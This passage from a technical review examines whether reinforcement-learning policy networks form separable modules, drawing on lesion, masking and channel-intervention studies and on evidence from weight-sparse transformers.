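| First half, intact | 80% | 8% | 12% | 0.67 |
| Second half, intact | 0% | 72% | 28% | 2.57 |
| Average, intact | 40% | 40% | 20% | 2.00 |
| First half, lesioned | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Second half, lesioned | 0% | 72% | 28% | 2.57 |
| Average, lesioned | 0% | 56% | 44% | 1.27 |

The ratio stays constant within each half, but the average falls from 2.0 to about 1.3, much like the change in the real agent. In the intact agent, most moves in the first half of the observations are forward or backward, so that half contributes few moves along the other two axes. After the lesion, the first half contributes as many of these moves as the second half, so its preference for vertical moves has more weight in the average.

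The change in the balance could therefore reflect new situations, this averaging effect, real dependence between the modules or a mixture of them. Dependence is impossible if the example is one of the obstacle agents that Soligo and colleagues describe as fully independent, because the forward and backward module in those agents has no path to the other logits. The shift must then come from the first two causes. If some connections remain, their effect can be measured only from the logits.

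### Controls on the same observations

Soligo and colleagues don't report comparing the modules with random groups of neurons, or running the intact and damaged networks on a fixed set of observations. These two controls would make the experiments much stronger.

For these lesions, each random group would need to keep the real module's "up" and "down" output neurons and replace only its hidden neurons with others from the same layers. A random group without those outputs could hardly suppress them with weights of −50, so beating it would prove little. If the random version suppresses vertical moves just as well as the real lesion, the effect comes from the output weights. If it also disturbs the horizontal logits much more, that would be good evidence for the boundary that the detection method found.

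Comparing the logits on fixed observations would avoid most of the problems with action frequencies. It requires only two passes through a very small network per observation, which would take far less computation than playing another 10,000 episodes.

Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that intervening on activations may work better than changing weights. For example, an interchange intervention on the module's hidden neurons would leave the output weights at their trained values. The agent could still move forward and backward, but it would choose these moves for the wrong situation. This would show whether the hidden neurons carry information about that axis. Negative saturation can hide this information because it makes the actions nearly impossible.

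### Disabling latent communities in CartPole agents

Ramavarapu and colleagues ran a larger lesion experiment that distinguishes more clearly between two kinds of damage. They pre-registered the design, meaning they recorded it before running the experiment. They tested 240 agents trained to balance the pole in CartPole, with 20 seeds for each combination of four neuron models and three regimes (dynamic, partial and sealed). The 60 agents with the flow model have continuous activity, so only the other 180 use spikes.

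Each network had a controller community of 36 neurons, two action communities of 16 neurons each, and two latent communities, which neither receive the observation directly nor choose an action. To find out what the latent communities contribute, the researchers switched off learning and ran each agent for 50 episodes intact and 50 under each type of damage. Each agent therefore served as its own control, and using the same random numbers throughout reduced the effect of chance on the results.

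#### Lesion and removal

In these networks, the effect of a neuron's outgoing connections depends on their shares of its total outgoing weight. If researchers delete some of the connections, they must decide whether the signal that used to travel along them disappears or moves to the remaining ones. Ramavarapu and colleagues tested both. In a "lesion", they cut the connections leaving the latent communities but let the controller keep sending part of its output there, where it was lost. In a "removal", they disconnected the latent communities entirely, so that the controller's output went to its other targets instead. If a neuron $j$ had sent a share $\ell_j$ of its output to the latent communities, each of its remaining shares $T_{ij}$ became

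$$T'_{ij} = \frac{T_{ij}}{1 - \ell_j}$$

Suppose two controller neurons are equally active. One sends 20% of its output to the "left" community, the other sends 80% to the "right" community, and both send the rest to the latent communities. "Right" then receives four times as much input as "left". A lesion preserves this ratio because it leaves the path from the controller to the actions unchanged. After a removal, each neuron sends all its output to its own action, and the preference for "right" disappears.

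The latent communities in this example matter because they absorb output that would otherwise reach the actions, which they can do without computing anything. A relay, by contrast, would pass on information that the action communities need, so cutting its outgoing connections should do serious damage.

The table gives the median change in return across the 20 agents in each group. The interaction column, which is not in the study, applies the earlier formula for joint lesions to these medians.

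| Neuron model | Regime | Lesion of first | Lesion of second | Lesion of both | Interaction | Removal of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Dynamic | −77 | −117 | −3 | +191 | −206 |
| Flow | Partial | +1 | 0 | −18 | −19 | −287 |
| Flow | Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −254 |
| Branching | Dynamic | +18 | +16 | +47 | +13 | −118 |
| Branching | Partial | +12 | +8 | −18 | −38 | −65 |
| Branching | Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −41 |
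| Quadratic | Dynamic | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −31 |
| Quadratic | Partial | +6 | +13 | +13 | −6 | −50 |
| Quadratic | Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −32 |
| Leaky | Dynamic | +1 | −2 | +2 | +3 | −112 |
| Leaky | Partial | +18 | +17 | +38 | +3 | −42 |
| Leaky | Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 |

Removal lowered the return in every group, but lesions of both communities mostly did little harm. The contrast is clearest in the sealed agents, which have no connections from the latent communities to the actions. A lesion therefore can't affect their behaviour, and their returns were identical to those of the intact agents. Removing the same communities, however, lowered the return of the sealed flow agents by 254 points. This loss must come from redirecting the controller's output, since nothing else that reaches the actions has changed.

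Ramavarapu and colleagues therefore describe the latent communities as sinks. Removing these communities raised the action communities' share of the controller's drive from between 0.08 and 0.49 to between 0.57 and 0.80, and the trained policies performed poorly after the change. The researchers also cut the direct connections from the controller to the actions, leaving only the route through the latent communities. Returns fell to between 10 and 32, about the same as the 22.8 from random actions, so the latent communities cannot sustain the policy alone.

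Some agents did better after a lesion. Cutting the output of both latent communities raised the median return by 47 points in the dynamic branching agents and by 38 in the partial leaky ones, so this output seems to have interfered with their policies. But the same lesion lowered the return by 18 points in two other groups, and lesions did not help in general.

Taken alone, the removal results would suggest that the latent communities are important for balancing the pole, but the lesion results would suggest that they are useless. The spiking study does not test whether the action communities are independent of each other, because the researchers damaged only the latent communities and the routes to and from the actions.

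#### When losing both is better than losing one

The dynamic flow agents are the main exception. Removing the output of one latent community lowered the score by a median of 77 points and removing the other lowered it by 117, but removing both lowered it by only 3. If the effects were additive, removing both would have lowered the score by 194 points, so the interaction is −3 − (−194) = +191.

The second lesion seems to repair most of the damage done by the first. Steps in the same process are a common cause of positive interactions, but if the two communities were such steps, losing both should do at least as much damage as losing the more important one. Ramavarapu and colleagues suggest that the two communities' small outputs balance each other. For example, one might push slightly towards "left" and the other equally towards "right". Losing either would leave the cart with a constant bias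 in one direction, and losing both would remove the bias.

Single lesions would be misleading here, because each community looks important although the agents hardly need either. Shapley values would also hide the fact that the two communities cancel each other out. Calculated from the medians, the values are about −19 points for the first community and +22 for the second, which suggests that one is mildly harmful and the other mildly useful.

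The figure of 191 needs some caution because it combines three medians, which may come from different agents. Suppose three agents change by −100, −100 and +100 points after the first lesion, and by −100, +100 and −100 after the second. If the effects add up exactly in every agent, the joint lesions change the returns by −200, 0 and 0. The medians for the first, second and joint lesions are then −100, −100 and 0, which gives an interaction of +200 even though no agent has any interaction.

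This explanation is unlikely for the flow agents, because it requires some of them to gain a lot of return from a single lesion. With learning switched off, the intact agents in this group averaged 464 of a possible 500 points, so most had little room to improve. If the effects of the two lesions add up and neither produces a large gain, an agent that loses almost nothing from the joint lesion must also lose almost nothing from either single lesion. About half of the agents lost 3 points or less from the joint lesion, so the median losses from the single lesions should also have been close to zero. At least some of these agents therefore probably have latent communities that interact, but the size of the interaction is uncertain. Calculating the interaction for each agent and then taking the median of those 20 values would measure it properly.

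It is also the only large interaction among the eight groups where one was possible. The next largest, −38 in the partial branching agents, comes from effects of at most 18 points in a group whose returns varied widely, so it could well be noise. Pre-registration makes the overall contrast between lesion and removal more trustworthy, but it does less to support an explanation for one unusual group.

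The opposite pattern, where single lesions do little and joint lesions do a lot, is easier to study in a system with a known structure. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes an artificial circuit with 24 components, not a reinforcement-learning agent. It includes three redundant pairs, each of which works as long as one member survives. Lesioning one component at a time would make these six look almost as unimportant as the five that contribute little or nothing. The circuit also contains two components with a standby duplicate. Disabling one of these causes damage, but substituting the duplicate's output restores the function.

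Researchers can use a circuit like this to test whether a lesion method finds the right answer before applying it to a trained agent. Checking every pair of the circuit's 24 components would take 276 joint lesions. An agent with three modules has only three pairs, so there is little reason to rely on single lesions there.

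## Experiments that locate functions in agents trained without a modularity penalty

The lesion experiments on grid-world agents start with groups of neurons and test what each group does. Other researchers start with a function, such as adding two numbers or navigating to a red object, and search an ordinary trained network for the parts that perform it. This method needs no modularity penalty, so it can show how networks become organised when training does not encourage modularity.

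### Learning which weights to keep

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, introduced a way to run this search with gradient descent. They freeze the trained weights and train a separate mask for each function, using only examples of that function. Each mask has one entry per weight, where 1 keeps the weight and 0 removes it.

Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, applied a simplified version to reinforcement-learning agents. It works as follows:

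1. Each weight $w_i$ gets a trainable score $l_i$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(l) = 1/(1+e^{-l})$ converts to a number between 0 and 1.
2. If this number is above 0.5, the weight keeps its trained value. Otherwise it becomes zero.
3. The masked network processes a batch of observations, and the loss compares its outputs with those of the full network.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the scores and leaves the weights alone.

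The loss trades fidelity against size:

$$L = \text{mean}\,(Q - Q_{\text{masked}})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(l_i)$$

where $Q$ and $Q_{\text{masked}}$ are the outputs of the full and masked networks.

The threshold creates a problem, because a tiny change in a score almost never moves it past the threshold. The true gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and the fidelity term could not guide the scores. The straight-through estimator avoids this by computing the outputs with the hard mask of ones and zeros, but computing the gradients as if the mask were $\sigma(l)$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the fidelity term with respect to the masked weight, the gradient for its score is

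$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i} = \sigma(l_i)\,(1-\sigma(l_i))\,(w_i g_i + \lambda)$$

The quantity $-w_i g_i$ is a rough estimate of how much the error would grow if the weight were removed. The weight's score rises if this estimate is larger than $\lambda$ and falls if it is smaller. For example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, a weight of 2 whose gradient is −0.3 has an estimate of 0.6, so its score rises. If the gradient were −0.02, the estimate would be 0.04 and the score would fall.

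The original version draws masks at random during training and keeps each weight with probability $\sigma(l)$, which starts at 0.9. Csordás and colleagues mask weights instead of neurons because two functions can use the same neuron through different weights. They also warn that the penalty's strength is critical. If the penalty is too weak, masks keep weights that a function hardly needs, and the network can seem to have no modules.

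### The same sum computed twice

Csordás and colleagues asked whether supervised networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when they need one function twice. To test reuse, they trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each addition had its own inputs and outputs. A network that used no more weights than it needed would do both additions with the same weights.

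The trained networks did not do this, and the masks for the two additions shared few weights. To check that the additions were separate, the researchers also inverted the mask for a + b, which removed every weight it had kept.

| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Feed-forward | All other weights | 20% | 94% |
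| Recurrent | Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Recurrent | All other weights | 2% | 100% |

An accuracy of 1% is about chance. In the recurrent network, the two additions are almost perfectly separate. The feed-forward network still gets a + b right 20% of the time without the weights in the mask for a + b, so some of the other weights can partly replace them.

The method can detect sharing, so the lack of sharing is not an artifact. When the researchers copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the hidden layers could not distinguish the two, the masks overlapped almost completely in those layers.

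In another experiment, the network used the same inputs and outputs for addition and multiplication, and an extra input specified the operation. The masks now shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether functions have the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the functions are.

### Agents with several targets

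Liu, Laux and colleagues studied agents trained on nearly identical tasks. In MiniGrid, an agent has to collect objects of a given colour (red, blue, purple or grey). In the underwater simulator HoloOcean, a vehicle has to find a given species, such as a crab, a shell or an octopus. The network has one label input per task, set to 1 for the current task and 0 for the others.

These are value networks trained with Double DQN, not actors trained with PPO. They estimate the expected return of each action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate, so the outputs guide the choice of action much as an actor's logits do.

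| | MiniGrid | HoloOcean |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removed | 12.82% | 33.37% |
| Share of remaining weights used in every task | 96.84% | 98.23% |
| Share of remaining weights specific to one task | 1.58% | 1.45% |
| Share of task-specific weights that come from label inputs | 81.25% | 85.46% |

Liu, Laux and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that the label is important for telling the tasks apart. But a high share is likely in any network that uses the label. While the agent looks for a blue object, the inputs for the other colours are zero, so the weights leading out of them have no effect and the penalty removes them from the blue mask. Likewise, weights from the blue input can have an effect only in the blue task.

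Only about 0.3% of the remaining weights in MiniGrid and 0.2% in HoloOcean are specific to one task and don't come from a label input. The agents seem to run nearly the same computation for every target, with the label adding a different constant to each neuron in the first hidden layer.

A weak penalty may partly explain this overlap. The masks kept about 87% of the weights in MiniGrid and 67% in HoloOcean, and a higher $\lambda$ might have left smaller subnetworks with less in common. The tasks also share their other inputs and all their outputs, a case where Csordás and colleagues would expect the most sharing.

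Most of the MiniGrid subnetworks performed best on their own task, and those for red and purple objects achieved nearly the same return as the full network. The blue subnetwork was weaker and less consistent, so its mask does not reliably show how the full network finds blue objects.

Lower returns on the other tasks are weak evidence of specialised skills. The red task doesn't require the weights from the blue input, so the red mask can remove them, and the red subnetwork then probably lacks the signal for which colour to find on the blue task. Shi and colleagues' retention tests had a similar problem, because their masks disconnected the outputs for every other rule.

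In HoloOcean, the full network had learned a mediocre policy with much the same return on every task. Its subnetworks performed about as well as the full network, including on tasks they were not selected for. If the policy made little use of the label, losing the label's weights would do little harm. The HoloOcean result therefore shows how a poorly trained network shares its weights, and a well-trained one might share them differently. Liu, Laux and colleagues suggest randomly removing label weights from the full network next, which would directly test how much the agent depends on them.

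### Memory in a DreamerV3 agent

In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) looked for the weights that the DreamerV3 agent needs to store and act on a memory. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and stores memories in a recurrent network. The researchers found subnetworks that kept full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters.

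The percentage depends on the size of the network and how strongly the search favors small masks, so it doesn't show that DreamerV3 is hundreds of times more modular than the navigation agents. A big network trained on a simple memory task may have a lot of capacity the task doesn't need.

The masks also improved agents that had not finished training. This is useful in practice, but it makes the subnetworks harder to interpret, because a subnetwork that outperforms the full network can't accurately describe what the full network was doing. Sobotka and colleagues have other evidence that the circuits matter in the intact agent, since editing the agent based on these circuits changed its behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average.

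### Sufficient, necessary and unique

Retention tests show whether a subnetwork is sufficient for a behaviour, and lesions show whether it is necessary. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) calls a subnetwork sufficient if it can produce the behaviour with little or nothing else present, and necessary if removing it from the full network removes the behaviour.

If two separate routes can each deliver the goal's position, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the position has to pass through two neurons in a row, both are necessary but neither is sufficient. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how corrupting one component at a time finds every step of a serial circuit but can miss parallel routes, while restoring one component at a time in a corrupted network finds the parallel routes but can miss steps of a serial circuit.

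More than one subnetwork can be both sufficient and necessary for the same function. For example, suppose three paths feed the logit for "right". Paths A and B each add the horizontal distance dx, and path C subtracts it.

| Paths left on | "Right" logit |
|---|---|
| A, B and C (intact) | dx |
| A only | dx |
| B only | dx |
| B and C (A disabled) | 0 |
| A and C (B disabled) | 0 |
| A and B (C disabled) | 2dx |

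Paths A and B each reproduce the intact logit alone, and disabling either one removes the agent's response to dx, so each passes both tests. A search for the smallest mask would return A or B, depending on the random seed, and would leave out C, although the intact agent uses all three paths.

Real networks may have many such alternatives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour in a language model. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of models based on the wiring of brains, also warns against judging a search by its overlap with a single reference circuit. Low overlap between the masks for two tasks is therefore ambiguous, because the search may have found different copies of something both tasks could use. The double-addition experiment mostly avoids this problem. If the recurrent network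 had contained a spare copy of the adder for a + b, its accuracy would not have fallen to 2% after the researchers inverted the mask.

#### Masks that create a function

Mask training can also produce a function that the network never had. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) describes masks trained on networks whose weights were random. According to *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), subnetworks selected this way reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) uses the same idea to learn thousands of tasks with a single fixed network. It makes little sense to say that a random network already contained a module for each task, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of learning.

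If the mask's loss rewards task performance, the masked network can outperform the full network. Liu, Laux and colleagues instead train the mask so that the masked network's outputs match the full network's, which discourages such improvements. But the masked network can still produce those outputs differently from the full network, as path A does in the example.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether their masks changed the computation by masking about half of a network's layers and leaving the rest unmasked. If the masked layers had started to compute something different, their outputs should have been less useful to the unmasked layers. Accuracy fell only slightly in every case except a large feed-forward network on the double-addition task with its early layers masked. A smaller version didn't have this problem, so the researchers suspect that the large one combined several parallel pathways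 and the mask cut some of them in half.

They also trained two masks for each of 100 combinations of a network and a pair of image classes. On average, 93% of the weights kept by at least one mask were kept by both, so the search was quite repeatable in those networks. Similar checks on the navigation agents would help, as would training a mask on an untrained copy of each network to see how much performance masking alone can produce.

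Testing whether a circuit is necessary requires a separate experiment from testing whether it is sufficient. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers found a sufficient circuit, then removed its connections from the full model and compared the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size. They also searched what was left for a backup circuit and found no strong one. Even a necessary circuit may not be specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that removing circuits built from large components of language models damaged performance on other tasks as much as on their own.

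### A maze agent's map of its goal

Other studies of agents look for whole channels instead of individual weights. In a convolutional network, a channel is the grid of activations produced by applying the same filter at every position. When the observation is a picture of a maze, a channel can therefore act as a map.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a policy network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

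About halfway through the network, they found 11 of 128 channels that seemed to mark the location of the cheese. They tested this with an interchange intervention, copying the activity of these channels from one maze into another and checking the agent's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Over 200 mazes, the preferred move changed 40% of the time when the two mazes had the cheese in different places, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the location of the cheese, along with some other information that affects the agent. Even if they carried the location perfectly, the move would change in well under 100% of cases, since the agent often heads for the corner anyway.

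The researchers also steered the agent by raising a single activation in one of these channels. They removed the cheese and scored how readily the agent moved to a chosen square by the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the path. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The small difference suggests that the channels are largely redundant, although the edits also differed in strength.

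Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so information about the cheese probably also reaches the later layers by other routes. Editing the 11 channels can partly redirect the agent, but these channels are not a complete module for seeking cheese.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to plan ahead. Two groups of researchers studied agents with a design called DRC. The network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels laid out like the board, and it runs through all three layers three times before every move.

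Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activity. The probes could use the activity at a given square to predict the direction in which the agent would next enter that square or push a box off it. The researchers added the probes' learned vectors to the activity to make the agent choose the longer of two routes, for itself or for a box. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

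| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The interventions worked in every layer, so the plan isn't confined to one layer. The evidence is weakest for boxes in the first layer, where the success rates of random directions varied widely (with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points).

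Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan directly from individual channels. Some channels are active wherever a box will later move up, others wherever it will move left, and so on. The researchers classified 59 of the 96 channels as "path channels" that hold the plan. The other 37 include channels for the next action, channels for object positions, and 21 that they could not label.

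To test this division, they erased the state a channel carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the channel's activity from the current observation. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also tried a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the share by 41.3%.

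This size-matched control makes the result much more convincing than a single lesion would. But the intervention removes only information carried over from earlier steps, so it shows where the agent keeps its plan without identifying all the channels the agent needs. For example, the channels for the next action are among the 37 whose memory matters little, yet by editing some of them the researchers could change the agent's move to a chosen alternative in 99.7% of cases.

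The path channels are specialised by direction but not causally independent. Taufeeque and colleagues found connections that pass activity from a channel for one direction to a channel for another, which lets a planned path turn a corner. A Sokoban agent with a separate module for each direction could hardly plan such a path. Channels with conflicting plans also suppress each other. The researchers found similar channels and connections in four other training runs.

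### When ordinary training separates functions

The agents trained without a modularity penalty mostly share weights between tasks or spread a function over interacting and redundant parts. In the grid worlds, visibly separate modules appeared only once the penalty was strong enough. So far, agents seem to need some pressure toward modularity during training to form clean modules.

This isn't a general rule. In the double-addition networks, ordinary training separated the two functions almost completely, probably because they had no inputs or outputs in common. The axis modules of the grid-world agents have separate outputs but share many inputs, so they fall between the double-addition networks and the navigation agents, whose functions share nearly all their inputs and outputs.

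Learned masks could test the effect of the penalty more directly. In grid-world agents trained with and without the connection cost, researchers could train one mask to preserve the horizontal logits and another to preserve the vertical ones. If the masks overlapped much less in the penalised agents at the same fidelity, the penalty would have separated functions that ordinary training leaves mixed. If they overlapped equally little in both, the penalty may only have made an existing division easier to see.

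## Use in auditing a policy, and evidence from larger networks

Looking inside a policy network can reveal faults that its score does not show. Soligo and colleagues give an example from the video game Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball and the first to score 21 points wins.

### The Pong audit

In Soligo and colleagues' version of Pong, the agent observes six numbers: the heights of the two paddles and the ball's position and velocity in each direction. Its policy network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and 435 parameters. After training with the connection cost and pruning, as few as 37 parameters were enough for an average score of 21, which means the agent won every game. Scores stayed close to 21 for penalty factors up to about 0.05, but above that some seeds did much worse.

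The sparse network kept strong connections from the input for the opponent's position. The opponent follows the ball, so an agent that relies on this input could fail against an opponent that moves differently. Soligo and colleagues therefore trained new agents without it. The new agents could still win every game, although their scores varied more at weak penalties.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this flaw in agents that choose their moves with a decision tree over named concepts, such as the vertical distance between two objects. The tree for Pong compared the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The heights of the opponent and the ball had a correlation above 99%. When the researchers hid the opponent but let it keep playing, both the tree agents and ordinary deep networks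 fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's choice, had not revealed the flaw because they marked the ball as well as both paddles.

Soligo and colleagues cite this work, so their example shows that a known flaw is visible in a sparse graph, but not that a reader would have found an unknown one. They also don't report testing the retrained agents against a different opponent. Without the input, an agent can't copy the opponent's movements, but it has still trained only against one that follows the ball.

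Modularity played no part in the discovery, because the paddle moves along a single axis and the network formed a single module. The graph was readable because it had few connections, which an ordinary sparsity penalty might also have produced. With only six inputs, a researcher could also have found the problem without looking inside the network, by scrambling each input in turn and watching the score.

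A sparsity penalty could also make this kind of flaw more likely. If two inputs carry almost the same information, the logarithmic penalty favours keeping only one, and the one kept may be the opponent's position. The penalty can't be the only cause, since Delfosse and colleagues' deep agents had the same problem without it. But this added risk is another reason to audit the exact network that will be used.

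### What a reader gains from modules

Soligo and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can be interpretable. It is simulatable if a person can predict its output, and decomposable if a person can understand its parts. Modules mainly help with decomposability. A reader who sees a module labeled "moves along the horizontal axis" knows which actions it controls, but still has to work through the weights to predict whether the agent will go left or right when a ball is beside it.

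Labels can also leave out part of the policy. In some of the "go to key" networks, one action lost all its connections. The agent could still choose it whenever its constant logit exceeded the others, but a reader who looked only at the modules could easily miss it.

Researchers have also tested how well people can read other kinds of policy. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), people worked out a driving policy's acceleration and lane changes. They found decision trees easier to simulate and quicker to validate than neural networks, and rated them more interpretable. In an earlier comparison, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave participants a simplified neural network because the real one for CartPole was too complicated to use as a decision aid, even without a hidden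 layer. In *ReShap* (2026), participants had to infer an Atari agent's next action from an interpretable version of its policy.

None of these studies compared modular networks with ordinary ones, and there doesn't seem to be a published user study that does. There is also no agreed measure of interpretability to use instead of a user study. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses proxies for simulatability that need no human participants, but a proxy can't establish that people understand a policy better. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge the lack of rigorous measures and leave user studies to future work.

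A useful study would need to separate the benefit of modules from that of small size. One group of participants could see a modular network with 50 connections, and another group a network with as many connections and a similar return but no clear modules. Both groups would predict the agent's moves in new situations and the effect of removing particular connections. If the groups did equally well, the modules would have added no benefit beyond that of small size.

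### Checking modules one at a time

Soligo and colleagues also suggest that independent modules could make formal verification easier. Verification means proving that a network has some property for every input in a given range, instead of testing examples. If hidden neurons output zero for negative inputs, each one is either on or off, so 20 of them have up to 1,048,576 combinations of states. Two separate modules of ten neurons have at most 1,024 combinations each, or 2,048 to check in total.

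The savings depend on causal independence. If neither module has a path to the other's logits, a proof about one module's logits holds whatever the other module does. The modules can share inputs as long as each proof covers all possible values of those inputs. If a weak connection remains between the modules, the proof needs a safety margin. For example, a connection of weight 0.1 from a neuron whose activity lies between 0 and 5 can raise a logit by up to 0.5, so any upper limit proved for that logit without the connection has to rise by 0.5.

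Even if the modules are perfectly independent, proofs about each one don't automatically guarantee how the agent behaves. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the highest logit, and it must never move right when a ball is directly to its right. Proving that the "right" logit is then at most −1 is not enough, because the other three logits could be even lower. A guarantee about the vertical module is also needed, such as that the larger of the "up" and "down" logits is always at least 0. If the agent instead samples its action from the softmax probabilities, the probability of moving right could still be as high as 27% under these two guarantees. Keeping it below 1% would require a gap of about 4.6 between the two bounds.

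As Soligo and colleagues increased the penalty in the obstacle tasks, the modules became fully independent, but the networks also prioritised the goal over the balls. At still higher penalties, the networks used only the goal's position. Such a network would be easy to analyse, but it would fail a test for avoiding balls. Anyone who wants a verifiable agent therefore has to check that the penalty hasn't removed the behaviour they want to verify.

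### Running time and memory

Soligo and colleagues have tested their detection method only on small networks with two hidden layers. On these networks, the running times of Louvain and the merging stage grew roughly in proportion to the number of connections. They caution that a rigorous conclusion would require tests on more and larger networks. If the pattern holds, making both hidden layers 100 times wider would multiply the connections between them, and the time needed to process those connections, by 10,000.

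Memory limited the researchers to recording 10,000 episodes at once. Pearson correlations depend only on sums of activities, their squares and their products, so a program can avoid this limit by running the episodes in batches, updating the sums after each batch and then discarding its recordings.

The number of neuron pairs is harder to avoid. A network with 100,000 neurons has about 5 billion pairs, and storing one correlation for each would take about 20 GB at 32-bit precision. Soligo and colleagues suggest processing smaller regions separately. This would take less memory but miss correlations between regions, so a module spanning two regions could look like two modules.

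### Circuit discovery on modular networks

Modular training might also help with other interpretation methods, such as automated circuit search. Nainani's 2024 comparison of digit classifiers is an early test of this. Its search covered neurons that detect straight lines as well as circles. The table shows how much the resulting circuits' outputs differed from the full network's (lower is better) and how long the search took.

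| Training | Output difference, circles | Search time, circles | Output difference, lines | Search time, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 95.4 s | 7.12 | 86.5 s |
| L1 | 2.34 | 94.3 s | 1.38 | 86.1 s |
| Brain-inspired modular training | 1.27 | 93.8 s | 1.33 | 84.5 s |

The search is only about 2% faster with the full method than with no penalty, probably because it tests every neuron, and removing weights doesn't reduce the number of neurons. For straight lines, L1 alone gives nearly the same output difference as the full method. The large gap between the penalised networks and the ordinary one may also be partly an effect of scale. Penalties shrink weights and can shrink the logits too, so the same relative error would give a smaller difference. Training with neuron swaps needed about 1.5 times as much memory. These results give little reason to expect that modules will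 greatly reduce the computation needed for circuit discovery in large networks.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The most detailed evidence from larger networks comes from models trained to be sparse, with no explicit pressure towards modules. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code at OpenAI. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

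They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes that could reach a target loss with every other node fixed at its average activity. At the same loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Disabling the circuits severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

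The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two types, and a later part of the network copies the type to the end of the string. A second circuit determines whether a list needs one or two closing brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The intact model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. This is stronger evidence for auditing than the Pong example, because Gao and colleagues used the explanation to find a new failure.

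Interpreting each of three circuits took roughly a day of a researcher's work, and the researchers had chosen these circuits because they seemed simple. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and a later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes both problems as unsolved.

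To avoid replacing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the translated change made the dense model much more likely to produce the other type. A bridge could in principle help explain an ordinary policy network without lowering its return, but the results so far are preliminary and cover two simple language tasks.

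#### Small circuits that mislead

Small circuits can also misrepresent what the full network does. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a replication on models trained on short stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which male names had to be followed by "is" and female names by "when". The circuit for the real task, matching pronouns to names, had about 10 nodes.

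In another test, the search used only sentences that mentioned one man and one woman. Many of the resulting circuits relied on a shortcut that the full model didn't depend on, and they failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those same-gender sentences.

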